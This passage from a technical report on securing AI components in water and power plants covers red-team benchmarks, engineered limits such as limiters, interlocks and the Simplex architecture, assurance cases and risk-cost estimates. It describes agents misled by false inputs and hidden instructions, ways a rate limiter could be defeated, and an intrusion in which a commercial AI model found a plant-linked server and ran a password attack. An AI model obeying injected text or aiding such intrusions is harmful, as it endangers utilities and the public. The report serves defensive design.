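NRT-Bench differs greatly from a real control room. The plant is a text-based simulation, and a program with fixed rules, rather than a human supervisor, approves or rejects the most important actions. A person might have stopped some of the attacks or been fooled by others. C also has much less authority than these agents, although it too might turn a false supplier notice into a work order.

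Another benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), tests how agents do engineering work when nobody is attacking them. The agents search a standard test grid for the pairs of simultaneous failures that would overload it most. The study compares scripted programs with three language-model agents that ran locally and one that used an OpenAI model. They differed in how often they found the worst cases, and also in whether they checked their answers in the simulator, repeated checks needlessly or supported their reports with evidence. An assessor of C should likewise read the log of its database queries along with the finished work order. If C names the right valve without looking up the pump's records, it may have guessed.

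*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that language-model agents on a simulated power distribution grid often checked their information without being told to, but false inputs still led them to approve unsafe actions.

### Can red-teaming show that a component is safe?

NRT-Bench is an example of red-teaming, in which testers simulate attacks to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. CISA and its partners recommend regular red-teaming for AI in operational technology. There is less agreement about what a utility may conclude when the testers find no weaknesses.

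Sceptics argue that red-teaming produces only examples of failure. Testers try the attacks they can think of in the time they have, and a real attacker may try others. The 3/n bound does not apply, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Lee and colleagues describe much the same limit in their own benchmark, which replays fixed attacks and does not estimate how badly a model would do against an attacker who adapts to it. They also cite earlier research on defences that stopped over 90% of single-message attacks, and so would have seemed strong to a tester who used only those. In that research, people who attacked the same defences over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time.

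Fixing the failures can make the next test less informative. If a supplier trains its model to resist the particular messages that worked, the model will pass when the testers repeat those messages but may still fail when they reword them. The testers therefore need to keep some attacks secret and write new ones for each test.

Defenders of red-teaming can point out that the same objections apply to conventional penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a network. Utilities find those tests useful without treating them as proof. A failed attempt also gives some indication of how much effort an attack takes. IEC 62443 already grades protection by the attacker's skill and resources, and a utility could hire testers on the same basis. If two testers with general skills and ordinary tools spend a week trying to make B write a dangerous setpoint and fail, that is some evidence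 that B belongs in a Level 2 zone. It is not evidence about Level 3, and it weakens as low-skilled attackers get better tools.

A red team can give more assurance when it can search more of the component's possible inputs. B reads a fixed set of sensors, each with a known range, so testers can combine their own ideas with a systematic computer search and report how much of the range they covered. They still cannot try every combination, but they can show that small errors in one or two sensors rarely change the dose much. C accepts almost any text, so nobody can say what fraction of possible messages a test has covered. The sceptics are mostly right about C, because failed attacks cannot prove that it ignores hidden instructions, although one successful attack would disprove it.

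The utility should therefore not accept "passed red-team testing" as a test result. Its contract can require C's supplier to report who did the testing, how long they had, what access they had to the model, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. A report of four successes in 200 attempts, with a description of the harm each could have done, is more useful to the maintenance supervisor than a certificate because it identifies specific mistakes to look for in the next work order.

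## Countermeasures that limit what an AI component can do

Failed attacks in testing cannot prove that an AI component is safe, so a utility also needs protection that works when the component is wrong. The main way to deal with an incomplete specification of the model is to specify the operating envelope of the process instead and have a conventional controller enforce it. The controller applies the same limits whether a bad setpoint comes from drift, poisoned training data or an intruder on component B's server.

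The argument holds only if the equipment that enforces the envelope is simple enough to verify and the AI component cannot change or bypass it.

### Sending data out without a way back in

An AI component that only reads data doesn't need a connection that can carry commands. In many installations, the AI server logs in to the historian to get new readings, and an intruder who takes over the server can use the same login. CISA and its partners prefer a push arrangement, in which the control network sends selected readings to a staging server and the AI component collects them there. The AI server then has no account or open connection that leads into the plant.

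A firewall can enforce the one-way flow of data, but a technician can misconfigure it. A data diode enforces the flow in hardware, typically with a light transmitter on the plant's side, a receiver on the other, and no return fibre. The transmitter gets no acknowledgement, so the software has to number the messages to reveal any that went missing.

The invented utility can put components A and C behind a diode. C loses no function because it can read a copy of the historian. A's alarms will need a separate screen in the control room, although CISA and its partners would prefer AI monitoring to appear on the screens operators already use. The diode does not stop C from writing a false work order, which would reach the technician through the office network.

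Component B has to send setpoints, so the utility has to restrict the component's permissions instead. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with other US departments, is not about AI, but it is useful here. Under zero trust, nobody gets access just because they are already connected to the network, and defenders assume an intruder has already got in. The guide warns that applying the office version of zero trust wholesale to OT is neither reasonable nor feasible.

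One of its measures is to set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. B could write only the requested dose and pump speed. It could not change the stored limits or load a new program. Many older PLCs cannot enforce this, because common industrial protocols such as Modbus let any device that can read a value also overwrite it. For those PLCs, the utility would need a small gateway in front of the PLC that passes B's two permitted values and blocks everything else.

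The guide recommends prioritizing digital signatures over encryption for most control messages. A signature would show that a setpoint came from B's server, but not that the setpoint was sensible. The guide also treats emergency access as essential, so operators need a documented way to bypass these restrictions, using an account that expires quickly and logs its use.

### Limits on value and speed

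Under US rules, the chlorine in treated surface water entering the pipes cannot stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L) for more than four hours, and its yearly average cannot exceed 4 mg/L. The utility sets its own limits within these. All the values in the table are illustrative.

| What the utility limits | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dose | 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L | Dosing PLC |
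| Change in dose | 0.2 mg/L per hour | Dosing PLC |
| Silence from B | Fallback after 15 minutes without a valid setpoint | Dosing PLC |
| Low chlorine at the treated-water tank | Fallback below 0.5 mg/L | Independent analyser, connected directly to the PLC |
| High chlorine at the treated-water tank | Pump stops and tank outlet closes above 3.5 mg/L | Independent analyser and a relay |

Every five minutes, the PLC reads B's request and applies the first two limits. One-twelfth of 0.2 is about 0.017, so

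lower = max(1.5, last dose − 0.017)

upper = min(3.0, last dose + 0.017)

new dose = min(upper, max(lower, request))

If the last dose was 2.0 and B requests 0.3, the PLC sets 1.983. Even if B kept requesting 0.3, the dose would take two and a half hours to reach 1.5 and would then stop falling. An engineer can prove that the dose stays within the lower and upper limits for every possible request, because the last line always gives a number between them.

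Small mistakes can defeat the limiter. If the PLC applied the 0.017 step to each message rather than to each five-minute period on its own clock, an attacker could move the dose across its whole range by sending 100 messages in a minute. The PLC also has to reject any request that isn't a valid number.

A limited dose can still be unsafe because water uses up part of the chlorine, an amount called the chlorine demand. If demand reaches 1.4 mg/L in warm weather, a dose of 1.5 mg/L leaves only 0.1 mg/L. The utility therefore also has to measure the remaining chlorine.

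### Interlocks outside the network

The high-chlorine interlock is needed even though the PLC never accepts a dose above 3.0 mg/L. The PLC sets the pump speed by multiplying the dose by the measured water flow, so if the flow meter shows twice the true flow, the pump delivers 6.0 mg/L while the operators' screen still shows 3.0. The interlock's relay uses neither the flow meter nor the network, so it still stops the pump, and an attacker would have to visit the plant to disable it. The relay also has to close the tank outlet, since stopping the pump alone would send out water without enough chlorine. The town then relies on stored water until staff find the fault.

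Separation also keeps the protective equipment easy to check, as the title of Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum's *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* suggests. If the relay shared a computer with B, every change to that computer would require rechecking the relay.

Interlocks like this are typical of cyber-informed engineering, an approach that Idaho National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy promote. Engineers consider digital attacks while designing the physical plant, instead of leaving them to security staff afterwards. Its twelve principles include starting from the worst consequences, building in physical controls and planning to operate through an attack. One way to apply the approach is consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, the method that assumes a skilled attacker will get in.

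Another principle is to simplify the design, which can be a reason not to use B. If a conventional controller that follows flow and measured chlorine would achieve most of the saving, the engineers should ask whether the plant needs a model.

### The Simplex architecture

A limiter clamps bad setpoints but leaves B in control, while the Simplex architecture can remove B from control. Simplex has an advanced controller that has not been fully verified, a simple baseline controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. At the utility, B is the advanced controller, the fixed setpoints serve as the baseline, and a short program in the PLC is the decision module.

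The idea dates back to Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and to work such as *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was first meant to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical equipment and update controllers while they ran. Sha later generalised the principle, and his doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) summarised the general version as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

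In a water plant, the decision module has to act while the baseline controller can still correct the dosing. It cannot wait to check the finished result, because by then the badly dosed water is already in the tank. Sorting a list is easier, because a simple program can check the output of a fast, untrusted one. If the output is wrong, a slow but proven program sorts the list again before the user sees the mistake.

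*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible states as those that satisfy every safety limit, and recoverable states as the admissible ones from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. Designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin based on the fastest possible rate of change and the length of a time step.

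For B, the lowest admissible chlorine level at the tank is 0.2 mg/L. The limiter lets the dose fall by 0.2 mg/L an hour, and the engineers assume that a sudden flood could raise demand by 0.3 in the same hour. The level could therefore fall by 0.5 mg/L an hour. Water takes 25 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the analyser, and up to five more pass before the PLC's next check. So half an hour's worth of badly dosed water may be on its way when the PLC reacts:

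0.2 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45

The utility rounds this up to get its fallback threshold of 0.5. When the PLC switches to fallback, it has to ignore the hourly limit on changes, which would otherwise delay the correction for hours. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a more flexible method, in which a decision module predicts the plant's future behaviour in real time. That may let B operate closer to the limit, but the utility would then have to verify the prediction program too.

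*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as keeping a plant under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. This holds only if the baseline controller is safe. The utility's fallback uses its old setpoints of 2.0 mg/L for clear water and 2.8 mg/L for muddy water, which a turbidity meter detects. If demand never exceeds 1.4 mg/L in clear water and 2.2 mg/L in muddy water, each setpoint leaves at least 0.6 mg/L. If a flood raised demand to 2.7 mg/L, even the muddy-water setpoint would leave only 0.1 mg/L, which is too little.

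Designers disagree about how to handle this weakness. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. One relies on verifying the monitor, the decision logic and the backup controller, while the other assumes nothing about the backup controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach. They prove that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks avoid collisions between F-16 aircraft despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands.

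The utility could use a small part of this idea. The PLC can estimate the current demand by subtracting the chlorine measured at the tank from the dose that the same water received 25 minutes earlier. If the fallback dose no longer exceeds that demand by at least 0.2, the PLC warns the operators before they need the fallback.

Someone also has to decide when B may resume control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the baseline controller stays in control permanently in the traditional design. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module switches back once the system is safe and stable. An automatic return suits a vehicle that needs its faster controller back within seconds. The water plant can run on fixed setpoints for days with little disadvantage, so an operator should find out what went wrong before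 restoring B.

### Running the plant by hand

The last fallback is for staff to operate the equipment by hand. In December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers manually and restored supply within hours. They could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies still had staff who knew how to use them.

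CISA and its partners ask owners to include in their incident plans ways to bypass or replace an AI system. According to the zero-trust guide, CISA also wants the plans to name who may disconnect a system, and wants owners to review the plans every quarter and test them at least once a year.

B's fallback should be tested more than once a year, because it can become outdated as well. Setpoints that suited the old pipes may be wrong after the utility relines them, and nobody will notice while B controls the dosing. The utility could run on its fixed setpoints for one day a month and dose by hand for one shift a quarter, with a different crew each time, recording how long each crew takes to reach a safe, steady dose. It could also use the days without B to measure how much chlorine B saves.

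### Harm that stays within the limits

B can still do damage within the envelope. For example, it could repeatedly run a booster pump for five minutes and stop it for five, which makes 144 starts a day. Each command is normal, but together they wear out the motor.

B could also lower water quality slowly. Suppose the chlorine level at the tank is normally 1.0 mg/L, and B holds it at 0.6, just above the fallback threshold. If chlorine in the pipes decays by 5% an hour, the water at a house 24 hours away would contain 0.18 mg/L instead of 0.29. Or B could waste chlorine by dosing 2.4 mg/L when 2.0 is enough, which uses 20% more and produces more of the by-products that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. An attacker who knows the limits can aim for any of these results.

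Engineers can address each example by limiting totals as well as single commands. The PLC could limit a pump to 12 starts a day and switch to fallback if the weekly average chlorine level at the tank drops below 0.8 mg/L. Staff could test the water at the far end of the network every week and compare each month's chlorine use with that of the same month in earlier years.

The objection still partly holds, because somebody has to think of each total to limit, and an attacker needs only one that was missed. The envelope specifies harm rather than behaviour, and that specification is also incomplete. However, it makes most of the remaining harm slow. If a dose can change by only 0.2 mg/L an hour, an operator has time to see a trend, and laboratory tests and maintenance inspections may reveal damage that builds up over weeks.

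### When the model and the checker share a false reading

A more serious objection is that B and the PLC's safety check may use the same chlorine analyser. If an attacker makes it read 0.5 mg/L too high, B lowers the dose and the check still passes, so the water is unsafe even though the proof about the limiter remains correct.

A second analyser of the same model helps less than it seems to. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated computing remains vulnerable to faults that the copies share, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the problem. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering, reports that the main worry from operating experience with nuclear software is faults common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

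The utility's independent analyser should therefore use a different measuring method, separate wiring and, if possible, a different technician for calibration. If the two analysers' readings differ by more than 0.3 mg/L, the PLC switches to the fixed setpoints. These depend on neither analyser, so the PLC can switch without determining which reading is correct.

An attacker who falsified both analysers by the same amount would still get past this check. The minimum dose of 1.5 mg/L would limit the harm, since it does not depend on any chlorine sensor. A manual test would eventually reveal the deception, but by then customers could have received water with too little chlorine for several hours. Using independent sensors makes it less likely that all of them are falsified together, but staff must maintain each extra sensor.

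### Limits too narrow to be worth having

TR 5469 also raises the opposite complaint, that a safe envelope can make the AI pointless. With a range of 1.9 to 2.1 mg/L, B could save at most 5% of the chlorine used by a fixed dose of 2.0 mg/L. Lowering the minimum to 1.5 mg/L would raise the maximum saving to 25%.

The limits could instead depend on conditions. The PLC could require at least 2.4 mg/L of chlorine when the water is muddy and allow a dose as low as 1.5 mg/L only when it is clear. It could also let the dose rise three times as fast as it may fall, since a sudden flood calls for more chlorine and the 3.0 mg/L maximum still applies. But each added condition makes the limiter harder to verify. A limiter with two conditions is still easy to check completely, while one with fifty would need much of the testing that B needs.

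The grid operator faces the same trade-off with its load forecast. It can compare the forecast with a simple estimate from yesterday's demand and today's temperature, and have staff investigate any difference above 5%. An attacker could still shift the forecast by up to 5% unnoticed. If demand is 60,000 megawatts, the operator needs 3,000 megawatts of reserve to cover that. A tolerance of 2% would reduce the reserve to 1,200 megawatts but would also reject the forecast on unusual days, when a good model is most useful.

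Sometimes the complaint is right. If the utility can't find limits that are both safe and wide enough for B to save money, it should keep the conventional controller.

### How much protection human approval gives

Many people prefer that an operator approve the AI's actions. CISA and its partners favour this for critical actions, partly because it keeps operators in practice for emergencies. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

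Having an operator approve each of B's setpoints would be difficult in practice. B requests one every five minutes, or 288 a day, and an operator who spent a minute on each would need almost five hours a day. Most requests would be harmless, so the operator would soon approve them without looking.

Control rooms are already busy. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US energy laboratory, notes that even ordinary weather can cause many alarms. In the worst cases, operators cannot keep up. Before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every two to three seconds. False alarms from component A and approval requests from component B would add to this load.

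People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, student volunteers did a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its wrong advice even though other instruments contradicted it. Trained operators may do better, but they also have far more time to grow used to a system.

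The evidence on lost skill is more mixed. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact even when they rarely practised it. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. If the same holds in a water plant, an operator who has relied on B for two years will still know how to turn the valve but may be slower to work out that the chlorine reading is wrong. The manual shifts should therefore include a faulty instrument.

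None of these studies involved water treatment or modern AI, but they suggest that approval can work only if the decisions are few, the person has time and a source of information other than the AI, and refusing is easy. C's work orders can meet these conditions if the maintenance supervisor checks each one against the equipment records. For B, people should approve only rare decisions, such as a change to the limits, a new version of the model or a return from fallback.

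The utility can test whether approval works by having a colleague put deliberate errors in C's drafts and keep a list of them. If the supervisor misses any, the colleague withdraws them before a technician sees them. If the supervisor catches all of 30 varied errors, the 3/n bound suggests a miss rate below 10% for errors of that kind. If the supervisor catches only 20, the utility shouldn't count the approval as much of a barrier.

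### Watching for drift and controlling changes

The limits stay fixed while B and the river change, so staff need to know when B is getting worse. An example from CISA and its partners uses statistical process control to find outliers in a maintenance model's output. The utility can do the same with B's doses. Suppose that in its first three months B's daily average was 0.15 mg/L below the old setpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L. Staff would investigate any day when the difference was more than three standard deviations from that average, which means outside the range of 0 to 0.30 mg/L below the old setpoint. If the daily values are normally distributed and nothing has changed, a day will fall outside this range about once a year.

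This chart may not reveal concept drift, since B can keep setting its usual doses after the pipes have changed. Staff should also plot the difference between the chlorine level B predicted at the tank and the level the analyser measured, and do the same for the far end of the network if B predicts the level there too. They must not let the software update the normal range automatically, or the range will shift to include a slow drift.

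CISA and its partners suggest that software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as an owner gains experience. The utility should add anomaly detection but keep its fixed limits, because a learned detector can drift too. The zero-trust guide describes a better fit, which CISA calls specification-based detection. This method defines the range of valid behaviour, much as a simple safety system does.

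An envelope makes retraining easier to manage. The limiter doesn't depend on B's weights, so the proof about it remains valid for every new version. The utility still has to repeat its tests of B for waste and slow harm. The guide recommends engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews for any change to OT, and a full backup immediately before and after. B's backup should include the old weights, so staff can restore the previous version quickly if the new one performs poorly.

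The log should record both the setpoint B requested and the one the PLC applied. If the PLC trimmed 2% of B's requests in spring and 15% in autumn, something has changed, even though every applied dose was within the limits. The utility should send its entries out of the control network as they accumulate, so that an intruder in the plant can't erase them.

### Supplier contract terms

Some protection depends on the terms the supplier agrees to. The table lists the terms that CISA and its partners recommend, the utility's own terms, and a way to check each one.

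| Contract term | How the utility can check it |
|---|---|
| Operators can switch off the AI features while the rest of the product keeps working | Switch them off during the acceptance test |
| The product runs on site without a constant internet connection | Unplug the connection for a week |
| The supplier lists the software and models in the product and says where each one runs | Compare the list with observed network traffic |
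| The supplier gives notice of each new model, and the utility may keep the old one until its tests are complete | Compare the model's hash with the approved one every month |
| The supplier reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice | Ask what it has reported to other customers |
| The supplier uses the utility's data only as agreed | Hard to check, so send only the readings that B needs |

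The first term matters most because a switch that works only through the supplier's cloud may fail during an attack. The utility should also allow the supplier remote access only during agreed maintenance periods, which the zero-trust guide describes as common practice.

A contract cannot replace the technical limits. If a supplier breaks its contract by installing an untested model overnight, the utility may win compensation months later, but the limiter in the PLC applies to the new model from its first request.

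### An assurance case for component B

The plant manager who has to approve B needs to see how these measures fit together, and an assurance case can show this. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each. A good case also states its assumptions and what would prove it wrong, so that a reviewer can challenge a specific step.

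The top claim for B is that no setpoint it sends, whether mistaken or malicious, can cause customers to receive water with an unsafe chlorine level. The case assumes that an attacker does not control the dosing PLC or falsify the independent analyser.

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PLC never applies a dose outside 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L on B's request | The limiter restricts every request | Proof of the program; tests on the spare PLC | A different program in the live PLC |
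| B cannot change the limits | B may write only two values | Attempts to write every other value from B's server | A shared password or a faulty gateway |
| Fallback starts in time | The 0.5 threshold allows for the fastest fall and the delay | Measured travel time to the analyser; flood records | Water that takes longer than 25 minutes |
| The fallback dose is safe | It exceeds the highest expected demand | Years of operating records; monthly fallback days | A flood worse than any on record |
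| High chlorine cannot leave the tank | The relay stops the pump and closes the outlet | Test of the relay with a high-chlorine sample | A valve that sticks open |

No row includes a claim that B is accurate, so the plant manager can accept the case without understanding B, and the case remains valid when B is retrained. The case does not cover worn pumps, wasted chlorine or low chlorine at the far end of the network. The utility needs separate claims for these, supported by weaker evidence such as weekly samples.

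An assurance case can also mislead, because a neat table makes weak evidence look organised. The person who wrote it usually wants the project to go ahead, so someone else should review it. At the utility, a reviewer might find that the 25-minute travel time came from a design drawing, and that the water could take 50 minutes at low flow overnight. Adding the five-minute wait for the next check gives 55 minutes, so the margin would have to be 0.5 × 55/60, or about 0.46 mg/L, and the fallback threshold would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.7 mg/L. B should stay in shadow mode until someone measures the travel time at the plant's lowest flow.

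## Estimating risk and deciding how much to spend

The plant manager now knows which measures would protect component B, but the independent analyser, the relay and the yearly tests cost money, and B might save only $80,000 a year. To decide which measures are worth buying, the utility has to estimate the cost of the attacks they would prevent.

### The J100 formula

The water sector's usual method comes from AWWA's *Risk and Resilience Management of Water and Wastewater Systems* (2010), known as J100. It grew out of work that began after the attacks of September 2001, when industry leaders asked for a single method that could compare risks across different kinds of infrastructure. Its designers wanted three to six employees to be able to finish an analysis in about a week once they had the documents. The central formula is

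risk = consequence × vulnerability × threat likelihood

Consequence is what the utility and the community lose if an attack succeeds. J100 counts deaths and injuries separately from financial losses. Vulnerability here means the probability that an attempt succeeds, though elsewhere in this report it means a weakness. Threat likelihood is how often someone attempts an attack, usually per year. The simpler formula from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance combines these last two into one likelihood. Separating them is useful because a utility can do a lot to reduce an attacker's chance of success but has very little influence over whether anyone tries.

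The team estimates the risk for each pair of an asset and a threat, then estimates it again as if a proposed countermeasure were in place. The reduction in risk is the countermeasure's benefit. Its cost includes the purchase price and the yearly running cost. The team ranks the countermeasures by benefit per dollar.

Threat likelihood is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. EPA's *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2021) acknowledges that an accurate figure may be beyond a utility's ability and offers default values as a starting point. For an armed assault, EPA assumed one attack every ten years among 100,000 possible targets:

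0.1 / 100,000 = 10⁻⁶ a year

Nobody had ever reported such an attack on a US water utility, so the one attack per decade is itself an assumption.

In 2019, EPA's default likelihood for a cyberattack on process control was 0.1 a year. EPA raised it to 1.0 in February 2021, citing the growing number of reported attacks, and advised every utility to expect to be a target. The change would have increased the calculated risk of such an attack tenfold for a utility that used the defaults, even if nothing at the plant had changed.

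EPA's value of 1.0 is reasonable if an "attempt" includes someone running a password-guessing program against every address they can find. Most such attempts fail, so the chance of success used with that value has to be low. A utility that combined 1.0 with the success rate of a skilled team would greatly overstate its risk.

### What attackers have done to water and power systems

Past incidents are the main evidence on likelihood, but many reports of "attacks on infrastructure" describe events in which nothing physical happened.

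An attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 caused a blackout that lasted until crews closed the breakers by hand. A year later, malware from a unit of Russian military intelligence caused a short blackout in Kyiv. According to Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, the attackers also tried and failed to disable protection features built into the grid. Disabling them could have led to lasting damage. Parts of the malware used information from the 2015 attack. The two blackouts are therefore not independent, so it would be a mistake to count them as two separate draws from a yearly rate.

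The US water attacks of July 2026 also affected physical equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes how attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of exposed PLCs, which stopped operators from monitoring the equipment and, in some cases, from controlling it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. At least one organisation found its control programs altered. CISA (2026) adds that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Neither document mentions anyone falling ill.

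IT Brew's *What should IT take away from cyberattacks on water infrastructure?* cites a later count of at least 12 affected states. Two groups with links to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), but the federal notice named no attacker. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reported that investigators were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity. Without knowing who the attackers were, nobody can say much about whether they intend to attack again.

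A similar campaign in November 2023 did less damage. A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers got into Israeli-made controllers at several US water utilities, many of which still had the default password. At Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers put a political message on the controller of a pumping station. Staff switched the station to manual operation, and customers kept their water.

The best-known water incident may not have been an attack. In February 2021, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office announced an unlawful intrusion at a small plant in Florida (*Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant*, 2021). Good Morning America reported that, according to investigators, someone had used remote access to raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million for a few minutes. An operator saw the change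 and reversed it. The water was not significantly affected, and the city manager said acidity alarms would have alerted staff anyway, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021).

Two years after the Oldsmar incident, the FBI told CyberScoop that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused it. The FBI did not explain when it had reached this conclusion or why it had not published it, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). By then, officials in Washington had been citing Oldsmar for two years as a reason to spend more on security. The incident is weak evidence about how often attackers strike but still good evidence about consequences, because a setting that an employee can raise a hundredfold by accident is equally dangerous if an attacker raises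 it.

In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of the water utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico, and then tried to reach the control network. The attack had no physical effects, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, a first-hand account by a company that analysed the attacker's files, found no evidence that the attempt to reach the control network succeeded.

These incidents are not enough to calculate a yearly rate of attack. CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems as targets in July 2026. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so if each target belonged to a different one, attackers went after about 1 in 500 that month. Even if every month were as bad, each utility would face only about 0.024 attempts a year. EPA's default of one attempt a year is about 40 times as high. Both figures can be right, because CISA counted only what it saw on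 one kind of exposed equipment, while EPA's value covers every kind of cyberattack on process control. The chance of being targeted in July was far higher than 1 in 500 for a utility with a PLC on a public cellular modem, while a utility without any exposed equipment was not open to this attack.

### How attackers' use of AI changes the estimate

The Monterrey attacker used commercial AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, for much of the technical work. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems or had set out to find any. Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the plant and singled it out as a valuable target. It then ran an automated password attack on the server's login page, but the attack failed.

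In 2020, Cary and Cebul predicted that machine learning would make the best attackers better and do little for unskilled ones, because damaging a plant takes detailed knowledge of how that plant works. The Monterrey case suggests that AI can already help an attacker without this knowledge find a control system. It doesn't show that AI can help the attacker damage one, since the attempt failed at the login page. Dragos found that the AI cut days or weeks of programming to hours but contributed no new techniques against OT. Dragos sells monitoring for control networks, so it has an interest in concluding that prevention alone is no longer enough. Its finding about techniques describes models from the winter of 2025–26, and newer models may do better.

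In J100 terms, AI mostly raises threat likelihood, because intruders who would once have only stolen office data may now try to attack the plant as well. It also raises the chance of success wherever a utility has weak passwords or exposed equipment, since a program can try known methods quickly. It changes consequence least, because a dosing pump can deliver the same maximum amount of chlorine whether or not the attacker used AI.

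None of the accounts of these incidents describes an attacker getting in through a utility's own AI component or manipulating one. This is weak evidence that such attacks are unlikely, because attackers have had few of these components to target and a utility might blame a manipulated model's bad setpoint on drift. Any estimate of the likelihood of an attack through component B is therefore a guess.

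### The expected loss from an attack through component B

The utility applies the formula to a single event, in which an attacker makes B send harmful setpoints and customers receive water with an unsafe chlorine level. It starts from EPA's figure of one attempt a year on process control and guesses that one attempt in ten would use B to change the dose, which gives 0.1 attempts a year. It puts the chance of success at 0.3 if none of the countermeasures from the previous section are in place. It expects a successful attack to cost $4 million, a fifth of its yearly revenue, for emergency supplies, flushing the pipes, repairs and claims.

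0.1 × 0.3 × $4,000,000 = $120,000 a year

The $120,000 is an average annual loss. The utility loses nothing in about 97 years out of 100 and $4 million in each of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the guess about the number of attempts. At 0.01 attempts a year the expected loss is $12,000, and at 0.5 it is $600,000. If every attempt on the control system went through B, the expected loss would be $1.2 million. If attackers' use of AI tripled the number of attempts from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, the expected loss would be $360,000, which is still within the range the utility already had to consider.

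The utility's own history can't narrow this range much. By the 3/T bound, ten years without a successful attack show only that the rate is below 0.3 a year, which is ten times the estimate of 0.03. Lowering the bound to 0.03 would take 100 years without a successful attack.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit on spending

How much the utility should spend on protection depends on how much that spending would reduce its expected loss of $120,000 a year, not just on the size of the loss. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models this decision by assuming that each additional dollar of protection removes less risk than the one before. In this model, the best amount to spend is the point at which the next dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss.

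One of the two families of curves that they studied makes the calculation easy. Let E be the expected loss without protection, z the amount spent, and k a measure of how effective the spending is. The total cost is what the utility spends plus the loss it still expects:

total cost = z + E·e^(−kz)

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives the best amount as a share of the expected loss:

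z / E = ln(kE) / (kE)

The function ln(x)/x is largest at x = e, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. So however effective the protection is, the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss. For the utility, that limit is about $44,000 a year.

The 37% is a ceiling, although people often quote it as a recommended budget. The best amount reaches $44,000 only if each $44,000 of spending removes 63% of the remaining risk. If $6,000 achieved the same reduction, the utility should spend only about $18,000, because little risk would be left after that. If the same reduction cost more than $120,000, the utility should spend nothing.

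Gordon and Loeb assume a single decision for a single period, so a utility has to spread the cost of long-lived equipment over the years it will last. They also assume that the owner is indifferent between a certain loss of $120,000 and a 3% chance of losing $4 million, although a small utility might reasonably pay extra to avoid the risk of the larger loss. In their model, spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but doesn't affect how many attacks are attempted, whereas real attackers may move to an easier target or find another way in.

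The assumption of smoothly diminishing returns is the most problematic. Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for their two families of curves and left open whether it held in general. In 2006, Jan Willemson showed that it did not, using a curve that met their conditions but for which the best amount to spend was up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, the share could approach 100%. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the 37% limit holds whenever each additional dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

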